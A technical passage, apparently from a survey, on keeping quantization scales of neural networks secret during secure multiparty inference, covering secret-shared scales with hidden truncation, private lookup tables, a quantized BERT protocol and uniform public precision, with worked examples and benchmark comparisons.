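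The opposing view is that a few numbers per layer are negligible compared with the millions of hidden weights and the information in the outputs. A classifier with 1,000 classes reveals at most about 10 bits with each predicted label, so after 100 queries, a client of MobileNet could have received as many bits from the labels as from all 28 multipliers. The attack in *Breaking TinyML* used 50,000 queries. On this view, the multipliers add little by comparison, and anyone who considers them dangerous needs to identify something they reveal that the labels do not.

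The multipliers might reveal the model's origin more readily than output labels do, because identifying the origin takes only a few bits and the multipliers describe individual layers, which labels reflect only indirectly. A language model with one public scale per 128 weights would also have to generate many tokens before its outputs carried as much information as its scales. With 7 billion weights, the scales contain 875 million bits. Each token from a 32,000-token vocabulary carries at most 15 bits, so matching the scales would take at least 58 million tokens.

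The owner also has more control over outputs than over scales. Limiting a client to 50 queries limits the information the labels reveal to about 500 bits, but a client who needs the multipliers to run the protocol has all of them before the first query.

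## Secret-shared scales and truncation by a hidden amount

A model owner can hide the scales and zero-points from everyone else by secret-sharing them along with the weights. Dalskov and colleagues did this for image classifiers quantized in the format of Jacob and colleagues, which fits separate parameters to each layer. They reasoned that parameters fitted this way "become information of the model" and must stay hidden from the servers. Their protocol lets the servers divide by a power of two without knowing which one.

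### From shared parameters to a layer's output

Secret zero-points need no more communication than public ones. The servers subtract the zero-points from the weights and inputs before the dot product and add the output zero-point to the result afterwards, and neither step requires messages.

The multiplier M takes more work to hide. It equals m'/2^ℓ, where m' is a stored integer, so multiplying by M means multiplying by m' and dropping the lowest ℓ bits. The servers can multiply by a secret-shared m', but they cannot drop bits without knowing how many. The owner therefore picks a public number L that is at least as large as every ℓ in the network, and secret-shares the power 2^(L−ℓ) for each layer. Multiplying by this power and then dropping L bits has the same effect as dropping ℓ bits.

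For each output of a layer, the servers go through six steps:

1. Subtract the shared zero-points from the shared weights and inputs, and compute the dot product.
2. Multiply the result by the shared m'.
3. Multiply by the shared power 2^(L−ℓ).
4. Drop the lowest L bits.
5. Add the shared zero-point of the output.
6. Clamp the result to the range from 0 to 255 by comparing it with both limits.

In the earlier example, the dot product was 1950 and the multiplier was 0.004, which gives m' = 1,099,511,628 and ℓ = 38. Dalskov and colleagues note that L = 63 is large enough for their format, so the owner secret-shares 2^(63 − 38) = 2^25 = 33,554,432.

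| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Dot product | 1950 |
| Times m' | 2,144,047,674,600, about 7.8 · 2^38 |
| Times 2^25 | about 7.8 · 2^63 |
| Drop 63 bits, rounding to nearest | 8 |
| Add the zero-point of 20 | 28 |
| Clamp | 28 |

The result is 28, as in the calculation with a public multiplier. To round to nearest, the servers must add one half before rounding down. Before step 3, one half corresponds to 2^(ℓ−1), which they don't know. After step 3, it corresponds to 2^(L−1), which is public, so they can add it then.

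At the end of the network, the servers can find the largest output in shared form and return only its position, which is the predicted class. Multiplying by a positive scale doesn't change which output is largest, so the client doesn't need the output scale. It needs at most the input's scale and zero-point.

### A hidden shift in small numbers

Suppose the servers hold shares of x = 1003 and have to drop three bits, and the public bound on the number of bits dropped is 8. The owner shares 2^(8−3) = 32. The servers multiply to get shares of 32 · 1003 = 32,096. They then drop eight bits, which divides by 256 and gives 125, the same as 1003/8 rounded down.

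If the hidden shift were 6, the owner would share 4 instead of 32. The servers would compute 4,012, drop eight bits and get 15, which is 1,003/64 rounded down. In both cases, the servers multiply once by a shared number and truncate once by eight bits.

Dalskov and colleagues have the owner, who knows the shift, share the power 2^(L − ℓ) directly. The owner could instead share the shift and let the servers compute the power, but this takes several more multiplications. The servers would need shares of the binary digits b_0, b_1, b_2 and so on of L − ℓ, and would multiply the factors 1 + b_i · (2^(2^i) − 1). For L − ℓ = 5, which is 101 in binary, the factors are 2, 1 and 16, and their product is 32.

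Step 4 is an ordinary truncation by a public number of bits. The servers create a shared random number r, reveal x + r, drop the lowest bits of both x + r and r, and subtract. In the earlier problem of dropping two bits from 25 modulo 256, suppose r = 200. The servers reveal 225, which leaks nothing about 25 because r is random. They ignore the top bit of each number, which leaves 97 and 72. Dropping two bits gives 24 and 18, and the difference is 6, the correct result.

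Sometimes the addition carries into the top bit. With r = 120, the servers reveal 145, whose top bit is 1, while the top bit of 120 is 0, which shows the carry. Without their top bits, 145 and 120 become 17 and 120, which truncate to 4 and 30, a difference of −26. The servers correct for the carry by adding 128/4 = 32, which again gives 6. They compute the correction in shared form, so nobody learns whether it was needed.

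This method works only if the secret's top bit is 0, so it cannot handle negative numbers. *SoK: Truncation Untangled* (Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle, 2025), a comparison of truncation protocols, describes a later modification that can handle them if the ring has one spare bit.

The result can also be one too high. With r = 203, the same steps turn 25 into 7 instead of 6. The probability of this error equals the fraction that truncation drops, so 6.25 becomes 7 a quarter of the time. A hidden shift does not change this probability. Both 1003/8 and 32,096/256 equal 125.375, and both round up to 126 with a probability of 37.5%.

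### What the servers can still learn

Dalskov and colleagues argue informally that the shift stays hidden because the power of two is secret-shared, the secure multiplication reveals nothing about its inputs, and the truncation always drops L bits. The argument assumes only that multiplication and public truncation are secure, so it applies to many secret-sharing protocols, including those that protect against malicious parties, which may deviate from the protocol.

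Researchers have disputed whether truncation with random rounding is secure. As Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues recount, critics objected that the result depends on the same random number that masks the secret, which standard security definitions do not allow. Other researchers answered that the existing protocols are provably secure under a different definition of what truncation should compute. The dispute concerns public shifts as much as hidden ones.

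The servers still see the type, order and size of the layers. They learn nothing from the bit-widths, because all weights and activations are 8-bit. They also can't tell whether a layer uses ReLU6, because this format makes ReLU6 part of the clamp in step 6, and the clamp's limits are the same whether or not the layer has an activation function. The multipliers would be the most obvious way to recognize a public base model, but the servers can't see them.

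The bound L can leak a little if the owner fits it to one network. Suppose the owner sets L to the largest shift in the network, which is 40. Jacob and colleagues' format uses 31 of those bits for the precision of m', which leaves 9 for the size of the multiplier. The smallest multiplier in the network is then between 2^−10 and 2^−9, or roughly 0.001 to 0.002. Owners can avoid this leak by using the same L for every model.

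### Why the ring has to grow

Multiplying by the power of two makes the numbers longer before truncation shortens them. For example, 1003 fits in 10 bits, but 1003 × 32 = 32,096 needs 15. In a 14-bit ring, 32,096 would wrap around to 15,712, and dropping the low eight bits would give 61 instead of 125.

In the full protocol, a dot product of up to 65,536 terms fits in 32 bits, m' takes up to 32 more, and the power can add another 32, so the worst case needs a 96-bit ring. Dalskov and colleagues calculated the sizes of the shifts and dot products in their networks and found that 72 bits were enough. They used this size for all 16 networks, so it reveals little about any one of them.

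Reducing L by 1 would make the required ring one bit smaller, because the servers hold 2^L times the layer's output just before the truncation. With L = 40, a 64-bit ring would leave 23 bits for the output and one for its sign, which is ample for most 8-bit networks. If a layer's multiplier were too small for this bound, the owner could round m' to fewer bits. For example, a layer with ℓ = 43 would lose 3 of the 31 bits of precision, which would rarely change an 8-bit output. But the servers might then no longer exactly match the same network's outputs on a phone.

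### Running times with hidden scales

Dalskov and colleagues tested 16 versions of MobileNet v1 under several threat models. The smallest classifies 39.5% of images correctly and the largest 70.0%. These are the results with a 72-bit ring and random rounding:

| Threat model | Smallest network | Largest network | Data sent per server, largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three servers, one semi-honest | 0.2 s | 3.5 s | 0.7 GB |
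| Three servers, one malicious | 5.3 s | 76.9 s | 46.4 GB |
| Two servers, one semi-honest | 139.5 s | 2,147 s | 3,170 GB |
| Two servers, one malicious | 1,265 s | 19,692 s | 27,653 GB |

The number of servers matters most. Three semi-honest servers can compute a dot product with the same communication as one multiplication, but two servers need prepared random numbers for every product in it. The largest MobileNet requires about 570 million products per image. Protecting against a malicious server also raises the time for one image from 36 minutes to about five and a half hours.

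For two servers with protection against malicious behavior, using a prime modulus instead of a power of two reduced the time for the largest network to 17,211 seconds and the data sent per server to 3,928 gigabytes. This was because the prime modulus let the servers prepare their random numbers with homomorphic encryption instead of oblivious transfer.

All these times include the preparation. The servers had 36 processor cores each and were in the same data center, linked by a 10-gigabit connection with delays of less than a millisecond. Servers run by separate organizations in different cities would take longer.

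Rounding exactly raises the time for the largest network from 3.5 to 13.1 seconds with three semi-honest servers, and from 2,147 to 2,943 seconds with two. Dalskov and colleagues reported 25.8 seconds for the same network with three servers in an earlier version of their work, from October 2019.

### The price of hiding the scales

The benchmarks all use hidden scales, so they don't show how much time the servers would save if the scales were public, but counting operations gives an estimate.

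With three semi-honest servers, each server sends one number per multiplication, which is 9 bytes in a 72-bit ring. A public multiplier would remove only the multiplications in steps 2 and 3, so hiding the multiplier takes 18 bytes per output. The largest MobileNet computes about 5 million outputs across all layers, so hiding the multipliers takes roughly 90 megabytes per server, or 13% of the 0.7 gigabytes in the table.

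A public multiplier would also allow a smaller ring. The longest dot products in this network have 1,024 terms and fit in 26 bits. Multiplying by m' brings them to 57 bits, so a 64-bit ring would be enough, and the remaining 0.61 gigabytes would shrink to about 0.54. By this estimate, hiding the scales increases the data each server sends by about 30%.

The two extra multiplications also add two rounds of messages per layer, or 56 rounds for the 28 layers. In a data center, these rounds take a small fraction of a second. With a delay of 50 milliseconds per round, they would add 2.8 seconds.

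The owner knows both m' and 2^(L−ℓ), so it could multiply them and share the product. In the example, this product is about 0.004 · 2^63, which is M as a fraction with 63 bits after the binary point. The servers would then multiply once instead of twice and drop 63 bits as before. This would halve the extra rounds and save about 45 megabytes per server.

With two servers, the extra multiplications matter even less, because hiding the scales adds about 10 million to the 570 million that the dot products already need, or less than 2%. The larger ring matters more. When the servers use oblivious transfer to prepare a multiplication, they need one transfer for each bit of the ring, and each transfer carries a number as long as the ring, so going from 64 to 72 bits can increase communication by up to 27%.

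These estimates are low partly because Dalskov and colleagues do not use quantization to shrink the ring. They use it because common machine learning software can produce quantized networks that run securely without modification. The estimates would be higher for a system that computes its dot products in a 16-bit or 32-bit ring. In the transformer layer that Wu and colleagues measured, for example, one multiplication by a private scale would cancel the savings from the smaller ring.

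Hiding the scales also adds proportionally more communication when truncation itself needs less. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues count 10 ring-sized numbers and three rounds for the three-server truncation of Dalskov and colleagues, and five numbers and one round for their own. The two multiplications that hide the scale would add six numbers in total, more than the five for the truncation itself. Some newer protocols merge truncation with the preceding multiplication and need no extra messages for it, provided that every server knows how many bits to drop.

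An owner who wants a faster system may still save more with a better truncation protocol than with public scales. Dalskov and colleagues ran ResNet-50 with their general truncation protocol and with one designed for three semi-honest servers. The servers create the random number r bit by bit in the general protocol, while in the specialized one the third server picks r and sends shares of it to the other two. The specialized protocol reduced the time from 18.9 to 4.7 seconds and the communication from 53 to 3.8 gigabytes.

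### Speech classification and Sharemind

In *Private Speech Classification with Secure Multiparty Computation*, Bittner, De Cock and Dowsley (2020) applied the method to speech. Their network recognizes eight emotional states, such as anger and calm, from recordings about 3.5 seconds long. It has 93,064 parameters, far fewer than an image classifier has. They used a 72-bit ring and truncated by a secret amount wherever the number of bits to drop had to stay hidden.

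They tested the method with three servers and with the client and model owner computing directly with each other. In the direct form, secret scales also protect the model from the client. With semi-honest parties, exact rounding and the faster of two types of machine, a classification took 4.2 seconds in the direct form and 0.26 seconds with three servers. The network needs about 855,000 products per recording, and hiding the multipliers adds about 13,000, or 1.5%.

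Bittner and colleagues also found that random rounding can considerably reduce accuracy, an effect that Dalskov and colleagues had expected to be small but did not test. The speech network classified 70.3% of the test recordings correctly with exact rounding, the same as without encryption, but only 64.4% with random rounding. Public scales would not have prevented this loss, because it comes from the truncation. An owner should therefore test a network with random rounding before relying on the faster running times.

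The speech system also hides the window size for average pooling, which replaces each block of neighboring values with their average. The owner secret-shares the window size, and the two parties divide by it with a secure division protocol. Bittner and colleagues note that revealing it would be faster. Hiding it seems to achieve nothing, because the parties must know which values belong to a block in order to add them up. They can also see that the first pooling step shrinks the array from 40 columns to 10, so the window size must be 4. The array dimensions do not reveal a scale, however.

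Eerikson and colleagues developed protocols on Sharemind, Cybernetica's MPC system, for PyTorch's per-tensor 8-bit quantization. Requantization takes a constant number of rounds, and they analyze how many bits the shares should have to make it efficient. Dalskov and colleagues made the same kind of choice when they settled on 72 bits.

On a local network, their system takes 24.3 seconds to classify each image with VGG16, averaged over many images. This figure is not directly comparable with the 3.5 seconds above, because VGG16 needs about 27 times as many multiplications per image as the largest MobileNet. It also doesn't show how much time secret scales add, because the abstract describes model parameters as a possible business secret but does not specify whether the protocols hide the scales.

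## Hiding the parameters inside private lookup tables

A model owner can also hide the scales by using them to compute a lookup table in advance. An operation on one 8-bit number has only 256 possible inputs, so the owner can compute all 256 results in the clear from the scales, zero-points and weights. The parties then look up the result they need without seeing the table. Lu and colleagues, who criticized earlier protocols for publishing scales, built an inference system on this idea.

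In the earlier dot-product example, the first weight was the integer 178 with a zero-point of 128, the input zero-point was 10 and the multiplier was 0.004. An input integer q therefore contributes 0.004 · 50 · (q − 10) = 0.2 · (q − 10) to the output. The owner calculates this for every q from 0 to 255 to get a table of values from −2 to 49. For the input 70, the entry is 12. The second weight has its own table, and its entry for the input 45 is −4.2, or −4 after rounding. Adding 12, −4 and the output zero-point of 20 gives 28, as before. The parties never multiply by 0.004, so they don't need to know it or share it.

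### Looking up a hidden entry

In the outsourced form, a lookup takes four steps:

1. The owner picks a random offset and rotates the table to the left by that many positions.
2. The owner splits the rotated table and the offset into shares and sends one share of each to each of the two servers.
3. Once the servers have shares of the input, they subtract their shares of the offset and reveal the difference.
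4. Each server reads the entry at the revealed position in its share of the table.

Suppose the table is (3, 1, 0, 2), with positions counted from 0 and all arithmetic modulo 4. The input is 2, so the answer should be 0. With an offset of 1, the rotated table is (1, 0, 2, 3).

| | First server | Second server | Sum modulo 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated table | 2, 3, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 1, 3 | 1, 0, 2, 3 |
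| Offset | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Input | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Input minus offset | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Entry at position 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The servers see only that the position is 1, and they learn nothing about the input from this because the offset is random. They get shares of the answer, which they can use as the input to the next lookup. For an 8-bit input, each server sends 8 bits, however complicated the operation is. The servers can apply a real-valued multiplier without a truncation protocol or a larger ring.

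Each rotated table can be used safely only once, as *ROTL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains for a similar protocol. If the servers used the same offset for the inputs 2 and 3, they would reveal positions 1 and 2 and learn that the second input was one larger than the first. The owner therefore must prepare new tables for every image or sentence a client submits.

Lu and colleagues assume that all parties are semi-honest. In the outsourced form, they also assume that the servers do not collude with each other or with the owner. The owner knows every offset and each server sees every revealed position, so the owner and one server could together read the client's data.

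### From one lookup to a network

In a linear layer, each input multiplies many weights. Lu and colleagues rotate all the tables for one input by the same offset, so the servers reveal one position and read an entry from each table. An input that multiplies 768 weights therefore needs 768 tables but only one exchange of messages.

If every product were rounded to a whole output step, the rounding errors in a sum of 768 products would typically add up to about 8 steps out of 256, which is too coarse. Lu and colleagues therefore use larger entries in these tables, such as 16 bits. If 8 of those bits come after the binary point, the typical error falls to about 0.03 steps. The servers can then drop the 8 extra bits from their shares without communicating and continue modulo 256, though the result may be off by one.

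The owner can also combine consecutive operations into one table. If a layer applies ReLU and the next layer multiplies by a weight, the owner fills the second layer's tables with the weight times the ReLU of each possible input, so ReLU needs no separate lookup. This works for any chain of operations on single numbers, and the combined table is no larger than the original ones.

Operations on two hidden numbers are harder, because a table indexed by two 8-bit inputs would have 65,536 entries. Transformers multiply hidden numbers together in their attention layers, and some image classifiers compare them in max pooling. Lu and colleagues reduce each input to 4 bits for these operations, so that the pair fits in an 8-bit index. Adding two arrays with different scales is easier, because a separate table can convert each array to the output scale.

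These tables hide most of the parameters discussed so far, including the multipliers and the scale ratios at additions. An owner could give every channel its own scale without adding communication. The parties cannot tell a ReLU table from a sigmoid table, and if the owner merges the activation function into the next layer, they cannot tell from the tables whether there is an activation function. The client's original input has too many possible values for a table, so the parties multiply it by a secret-shared version of the input scale.

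The table sizes, and therefore the bit-widths, remain public. The parties also know how many lookups each layer needs and which results to add together, which reveals much of the architecture. Lu and colleagues give a simulation-based proof that a lookup in the client-server form reveals nothing else to a semi-honest party.

### Rotating the table without a helper

In the client-server form, the owner is one of the two computing parties. Lu and colleagues stress in their conference slides that the owner must not know the offset, because it could add the offset to the revealed position and get the client's data. The owner therefore cannot rotate the table alone, and neither can the client, which must not see the entries.

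To solve this, the owner and the client split the offset between them. In the example, the owner's part is 3 and the client's is 2, which sum to 1 modulo 4. The owner first rotates the table by 3 positions and gets (2, 3, 1, 0). The parties then rotate this by 2 more positions without revealing the 2 to the owner or the table to the client.

For this second rotation, they use a form of oblivious transfer that gives the owner four columns of random numbers and the client all but one of them. The position of the missing column is the client's part of the offset, and the owner does not learn it. Both parties then shift row 1 of the grid to the right by one position, row 2 by two and row 3 by three. The client's gaps started in a single column, but now every row and every column has exactly one. The numbers in parentheses are the ones the client lacks:

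| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Row sum modulo 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 1 | 1 | (3) | 2 | 3 |
| Row 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | (1) | 1 |
| Row 2 | (0) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 3 | (2) | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Column sum modulo 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | |

The client cannot calculate any of these sums, but it can calculate some of their differences. Row 0 and column 2 have the same gap, so subtracting column 2 from row 0 cancels the missing 3 and leaves 3 − 2 = 1. The client also subtracts column 3 from row 1, column 0 from row 2 and column 1 from row 3. Its four differences are (1, 1, 3, 3).

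The owner subtracts the column sums from its table and sends the result, (0, 3, 3, 0), to the client. This reveals nothing about the table, because every column contains a random number that the client does not have. The client rotates the list by 2 positions to get (3, 0, 0, 3), subtracts its differences, and keeps (2, 3, 1, 0) as its share of the rotated table. The owner keeps the row sums, (3, 1, 1, 3), as its share. These are the same shares the two servers held in the first example.

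(In a 2024 preprint, Lu and colleagues shift both the rows and the tables left, and in the published version they shift both right. The gaps line up only if the two directions differ, as they do here.)

A table with 256 entries of 8 bits takes about 3,100 bits of communication, according to Hou and colleagues' formula for this kind of rotation. The masked table accounts for 2,048 of them and the oblivious transfer for the rest. The work needed to generate the random grid grows with the square of the table size. An 8-bit input needs a grid of 65,536 numbers, while a 16-bit input would need more than 4 billion.

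### Earlier lookup protocols

Most earlier lookup protocols assume that both parties know the table, which is reasonable for a standard function such as a sigmoid. FLUTE (2023) turns the table into a logical formula that both parties evaluate on their shares. Hou and colleagues' protocol rotates a list of bits with a single 1 in it, and each party then combines its share of the list with the whole table. Rotating single bits takes less communication than rotating full entries, but the client would have to see a table that contains the owner's weights and scales.

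SP-LUT, a 2017 protocol, appears to be an exception. As Hou and colleagues describe it, one party calculates the answer for every possible value of the other party's share, masks them all with the same random number, and lets the other party fetch one by oblivious transfer. Only the first party uses the table, so a model owner could in principle keep it private.

In SP-LUT, the owner has to send all the masked answers after the input arrives, which takes about 2,060 bits per lookup for 256 entries of 8 bits. The rotated table uses more communication in total, about 3,100 bits, but the parties exchange only 16 of those bits after the input arrives, so its main advantage over SP-LUT is a faster response.

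Lu and colleagues also considered garbled circuits, which can keep a table private. The best garbled-circuit method takes about 20,000 bits per lookup, according to the formula they cite. Their protocol was about 100 times more efficient than garbled circuits in their own tests on a local network.

### Speed with and without preparation

Lu and colleagues report that their system is 40 to 60 times faster than CrypTFlow2 on image classifiers. This compares CrypTFlow2's full running time with the lookup system's online time, which starts when the client's input arrives. It leaves out the time for preparing the tables. The figures for one image in the client-server form show how much that matters:

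| | Time, local network | Time, wide-area network | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, CrypTFlow2 | 44.3 s | 293.6 s | 26.1 GB |
| SqueezeNet, lookup tables, online | 1.7 s | 5.9 s | 0.08 GB |
| SqueezeNet, lookup tables, preparation | 80.5 s | 440.2 s | 108.0 GB |
| ResNet-50, CrypTFlow2 | 619.4 s | 3,611.6 s | 370.8 GB |
| ResNet-50, lookup tables, online | 7.3 s | 13.5 s | 0.45 GB |
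| ResNet-50, lookup tables, preparation | 352.4 s | 1,586.6 s | 481.8 GB |

The online speedups in the table range from 27 times for SqueezeNet on a local network to 268 times for ResNet-50 on a wide-area network. With preparation included, the lookup system is about twice as fast as CrypTFlow2 on ResNet-50 but 1.5 to 1.9 times slower on SqueezeNet. It also needs more communication for both models, about four times as much for SqueezeNet.

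The preparation times may be too low. The wide-area network's stated bandwidth is 40 megabytes per second, so sending 481.8 gigabytes would take more than three hours, not 26 minutes. CrypTFlow2's times are also too short for the amount of data it transfers, but by a smaller factor.

Preparing in advance suits a client who submits an occasional image and can exchange data overnight. It does not help a busy service, because each image needs a new set of tables. In the outsourced form, preparation takes much less work, since the owner rotates the tables itself and only has to send out the shares.

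Lu and colleagues also compared their online times with those of Falcon and Bicoptor, two three-server systems that use graphics processors. On a local network, VGG16 processed a batch of 240 small photographs in 2.3 seconds with lookup tables, 15.2 seconds with Bicoptor and 54.3 seconds with Falcon. They took the results for the other two systems from earlier publications and simulated the same network conditions for their own.

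For language models, they report online speedups of 10 to 25 times over CrypTen and Sigma. The advantage depends on the hardware. On a local network, the lookup system ran GPT-2 about 10 times faster than Sigma did on CPUs. When Sigma used a GPU and the lookup system used many CPU threads, the lookup system was about three times faster.

The speed of a single lookup is less clear. The published paper's abstract gives 2^26, or 67 million, lookups per second on one processor core, while its introduction gives 10 million. The 2024 preprint gives only 2^15, or about 33,000, although it reports the same running times for the image classifiers as the published version.

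### Accuracy

Quantizing to 8 bits hardly changed the accuracy of the image classifiers, but it reduced that of the language models, which Lu and colleagues tested on recognizing paraphrases:

| Model and data | Original | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 58.19% | 58.10% |
| ResNet | 80.24% | 80.39% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.52% | 91.53% |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 58.63% | 58.46% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.72% | 92.73% |
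| VGG, Tiny ImageNet | 68.08% | 68.18% |
| GPT-2, paraphrases | 67.41% | 61.27% |
| GPT-Neo, paraphrases | 70.34% | 67.42% |

The first six results come from TensorRT, Nvidia's software for ordinary inference, so they show the effect of quantization alone, without any errors the protocol might add.

Most of the accuracy loss in the language models came from layer normalization, which rescales each layer's activations to a standard mean and spread. Using 16 bits for this step alone brought accuracy close to that of a fully 16-bit model, which was within one percentage point of the original model's accuracy. But a lookup table with a 16-bit input has 65,536 entries, 256 times as many as one with an 8-bit input. The speedups for language models are for 8-bit versions.

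### A lighter protocol for BERT

Preparing a table for every multiplication takes too many resources for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore returns to ordinary secure multiplication for the linear layers and keeps tables for the other steps. Its version of BERT has 1-bit weights, each −1 or 1, and 4-bit activations.

The paper puts the preparation for the earlier system at 256 bits per multiplication, which is too low. A table for an 8-bit input has 256 one-byte entries, so the correct figure is 256 bytes, or 2,048 bits. The measured communication also suggests a higher number. ResNet-50 needs about 3.8 billion operations, so 481.8 gigabytes is about 1,000 bits per operation. The higher figure strengthens the argument for avoiding these tables.

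The new protocol adds an assistant as a third party alongside the model owner and the client, because dot products need much less communication with three parties than with two.

The owner hides a layer's multiplier M by multiplying the layer's weights by M before sharing them. M is a fraction, so the owner first scales it up by 2^12 and rounds down. If M = 0.025, the result is 102, and the layer's weights become −102 and 102 instead of −1 and 1. The parties compute the dot product with these weights modulo 2^16 and keep only the top 4 bits, which divides by 2^12 and undoes the scaling.

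For example, suppose the dot product with the original weights would be 150. The exact output is then 0.025 · 150 = 3.75. With the scaled weights, the parties get 102 · 150 = 15,300. Dividing by 4,096 gives about 3.74, and the top 4 bits contain 3. Hiding the multiplier this way requires no extra secure multiplication, whereas the protocol of Dalskov and colleagues needs two for each output.

The client and the assistant hold the result as two shares. Each drops the low 12 bits of its own share and continues modulo 16. This requires no messages, but the result can be off by one, for example 2 instead of 3. An error of one matters more on a scale with 16 steps than on one with 256.

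Lu and colleagues also omit clipping, because they found that values outside the 4-bit range did not affect the results. In the protocol's arithmetic, however, an output of 9 would wrap around to −7 instead of stopping at the maximum of 7. Omitting clipping is therefore safe only if such values are rare.

The next layer needs 16-bit inputs, so the parties use a lookup table to convert each 4-bit activation. The table has 16 entries of 16 bits each, or 256 bits. For one token and a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the conversions and dot products take roughly 30 kilobytes of communication. With a separate 8-bit table for every weight, preparing the same layer would take about 151 megabytes.

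### Where the other scales go

Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, uses two tables. The first calculates e^(s·d), where s is the scale of the scores and d is the difference between a score and the largest score. The owner builds s into this table, so the other parties do not see it. The second table divides each exponential by the sum of all of them.

The division table has two 4-bit inputs, and joining two sets of 4-bit shares into shares of one 8-bit number would require a resource-intensive conversion. Lu and colleagues avoid this conversion by arranging the 256 entries in 16 blocks of 16. The owner rotates the order of the blocks by one random offset and the entries within every block by another. The client and the assistant reveal one masked position for the block and one for the entry, so the two inputs can stay separate.

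Lu and colleagues give less detail for attention layers, saying only that a similar strategy works. In these layers the parties multiply activations by activations, so the owner has no weights to combine with the multiplier. In layer normalization, the parties multiply the variance by a factor that contains s_x²/s_y, where s_x is the scale of the layer's input and s_y is the scale of the variance. Lu and colleagues do not specify whether this factor is secret. If it were public, it would reveal a relation between the two scales.

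An owner could close this gap with the conversion tables. The table that expands a 4-bit activation to 16 bits normally returns the same number, but the owner could make it return that number times the secret multiplier. If the parties use such a table for one of the two factors in each product, the multiplier stays hidden without another secure multiplication.

The bit-widths and table sizes are public, but they are the same for every model that uses this design. The owner also publishes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, so that the client can look up its own text locally. The client then needs the embeddings' scale to quantize them to 4 bits.

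Publishing the embeddings could reveal far more than publishing the scales would. BERT-base has about 30,000 tokens with 768 numbers each, so its embeddings contain about a fifth of its 110 million parameters. If the owner fine-tuned a public model, an attacker could easily recognize it by comparing millions of numbers directly. Hiding the scales would then do little to conceal the model's origin.

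The protocol assumes that all parties are semi-honest and that the assistant does not collude with the owner or the client. Working with the owner, the assistant could recover the client's data, and working with the client, it could recover the weights and scales.

### Accuracy and speed of the BERT protocol

The low precision reduces BERT's average score on a standard set of language tasks from 87.2 to 82.9. The score for judging the sentiment of film reviews falls only from 93.2 to 91.3. On RTE, a small data set for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the score falls from 72.2 to 58.8, where guessing would give about 50.

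Lu and colleagues report speedups of up to 9 times over Sigma, 22 times over CrypTen and 8 times over their own earlier system. On a local network with four processor threads for each system, theirs took 1.3 seconds and Sigma took 12.3 seconds. In the comparison with CrypTen, their system took 0.97 seconds on 96 processor threads, while CrypTen took 21.6 seconds on a graphics processor. Sigma and CrypTen both run BERT at much higher precision, so part of the speedup comes from using smaller numbers rather than from the protocol.

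With preparation included, the new protocol uses 34 megabytes of communication for 8 tokens, compared with 43 for Sigma and 3,921 for CrypTen. Its advantage over Sigma is much smaller in communication than in running time.

The comparison with the earlier system uses two different models. For 8 and 16 tokens, the times given for the earlier system are the same as its published times for 8-bit GPT-2 on a graphics processor over a wide-area network, but Lu and colleagues describe them as times for 96 processor threads. With the published 96-thread times, the speedup would be 8.1 times for 8 tokens and 6.2 times for 16.

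On a local network, the earlier system may still respond faster. With 96 threads, its online time for GPT-2 with 8 tokens was 43 milliseconds, while the new protocol took 970 milliseconds for BERT. The BERT time may include preparation or reflect a longer input, so the two figures do not show which protocol is faster once the tables are ready.

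## Making the public parameters uninformative

A model owner can also leave the quantization parameters public but choose them so that they reveal little or nothing about the model. This keeps the faster arithmetic of public scales but usually loses some accuracy or requires a larger ring.

### One precision for every model

If a protocol uses the same ring size and number of fractional bits for every model, its scales reveal nothing about any of them. But the setting must be precise enough for all the models. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues tested this on image classifiers of different sizes. In a 16-bit ring, a small network recognized handwritten digits as accurately as without encryption, but ResNet-50 classified at most 40% of small photographs correctly, and VGG16 at most 20% of 128 larger ones. In a 32-bit ring with 7 fractional bits, VGG16 matched its unencrypted accuracy of over 80%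 with all but one of the truncation methods.

They recommend a 32-bit ring with 10 fractional bits for most image classifiers, and consider 64 bits a "future-proof" choice for larger models. With three servers, going from 32 to 64 bits raised VGG16's communication from about 1 to 2 gigabytes per image. On a 1-gigabit network, it raised the running time from 8.8 to 20.8 seconds. Even the 64-bit ring is smaller than the 72-bit ring that Dalskov and colleagues used to hide 8-bit scales.

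The number of fractional bits reveals something about the model if the owner tunes it to the model. Picking the best of the five settings from 8 to 12 reveals at most about 2.3 bits of information, but this could include a hint about how the owner trained the model. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues found that 5 fractional bits were enough for a ResNet-50 trained without weight decay, but that the network needed more when trained with weight decay, which keeps weights small.

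Language models are harder to fit into one format because their intermediate values vary more. In *SPRINT*, Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) used 16 fractional bits in a 64-bit ring for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. On two large data sets, some values became too large for the inverse square root protocol, and accuracy fell almost to chance. They solved this by dividing values above 100 by 1,000 before taking the inverse square root and correcting the result afterwards. Such thresholds are also public parameters, so they should be the same for every model.

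Wu and colleagues use two fixed formats, with a 32-bit ring for most of the computation, but the loss of accuracy is less predictable. The larger BERT's score fell from 63.1 to 56.3 on the small grammar data set and hardly changed on three other tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to unstable training on so little data.

### Powers of two

If a network needs a separate scale for each layer, the owner can round each one up to a power of two. An observer then learns the layer's range only to within a factor of two. Rounding up widens the steps between neighboring values by less than a factor of two, so it loses less than one bit of precision.

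For 8-bit weights, this loss should be small. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) compares 8-bit and 6-bit weights in ResNet18, an image classifier. Removing two bits reduced accuracy from 69.6% to 69.1% with one scale per channel and to 63.9% with one scale per layer. Each bit matters more at lower precision. With 4-bit weights and one scale per channel, accuracy was only 44.5%.

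The owner can hide the remaining range by giving every layer the same power of two as its public multiplier. The BERT protocol of Lu and colleagues does this by folding each layer's true multiplier, scaled up by 2^12, into the secret weights. The same arithmetic works for 8-bit networks. For network A from the earlier example, whose largest integer weight is 127 in every layer, it gives:

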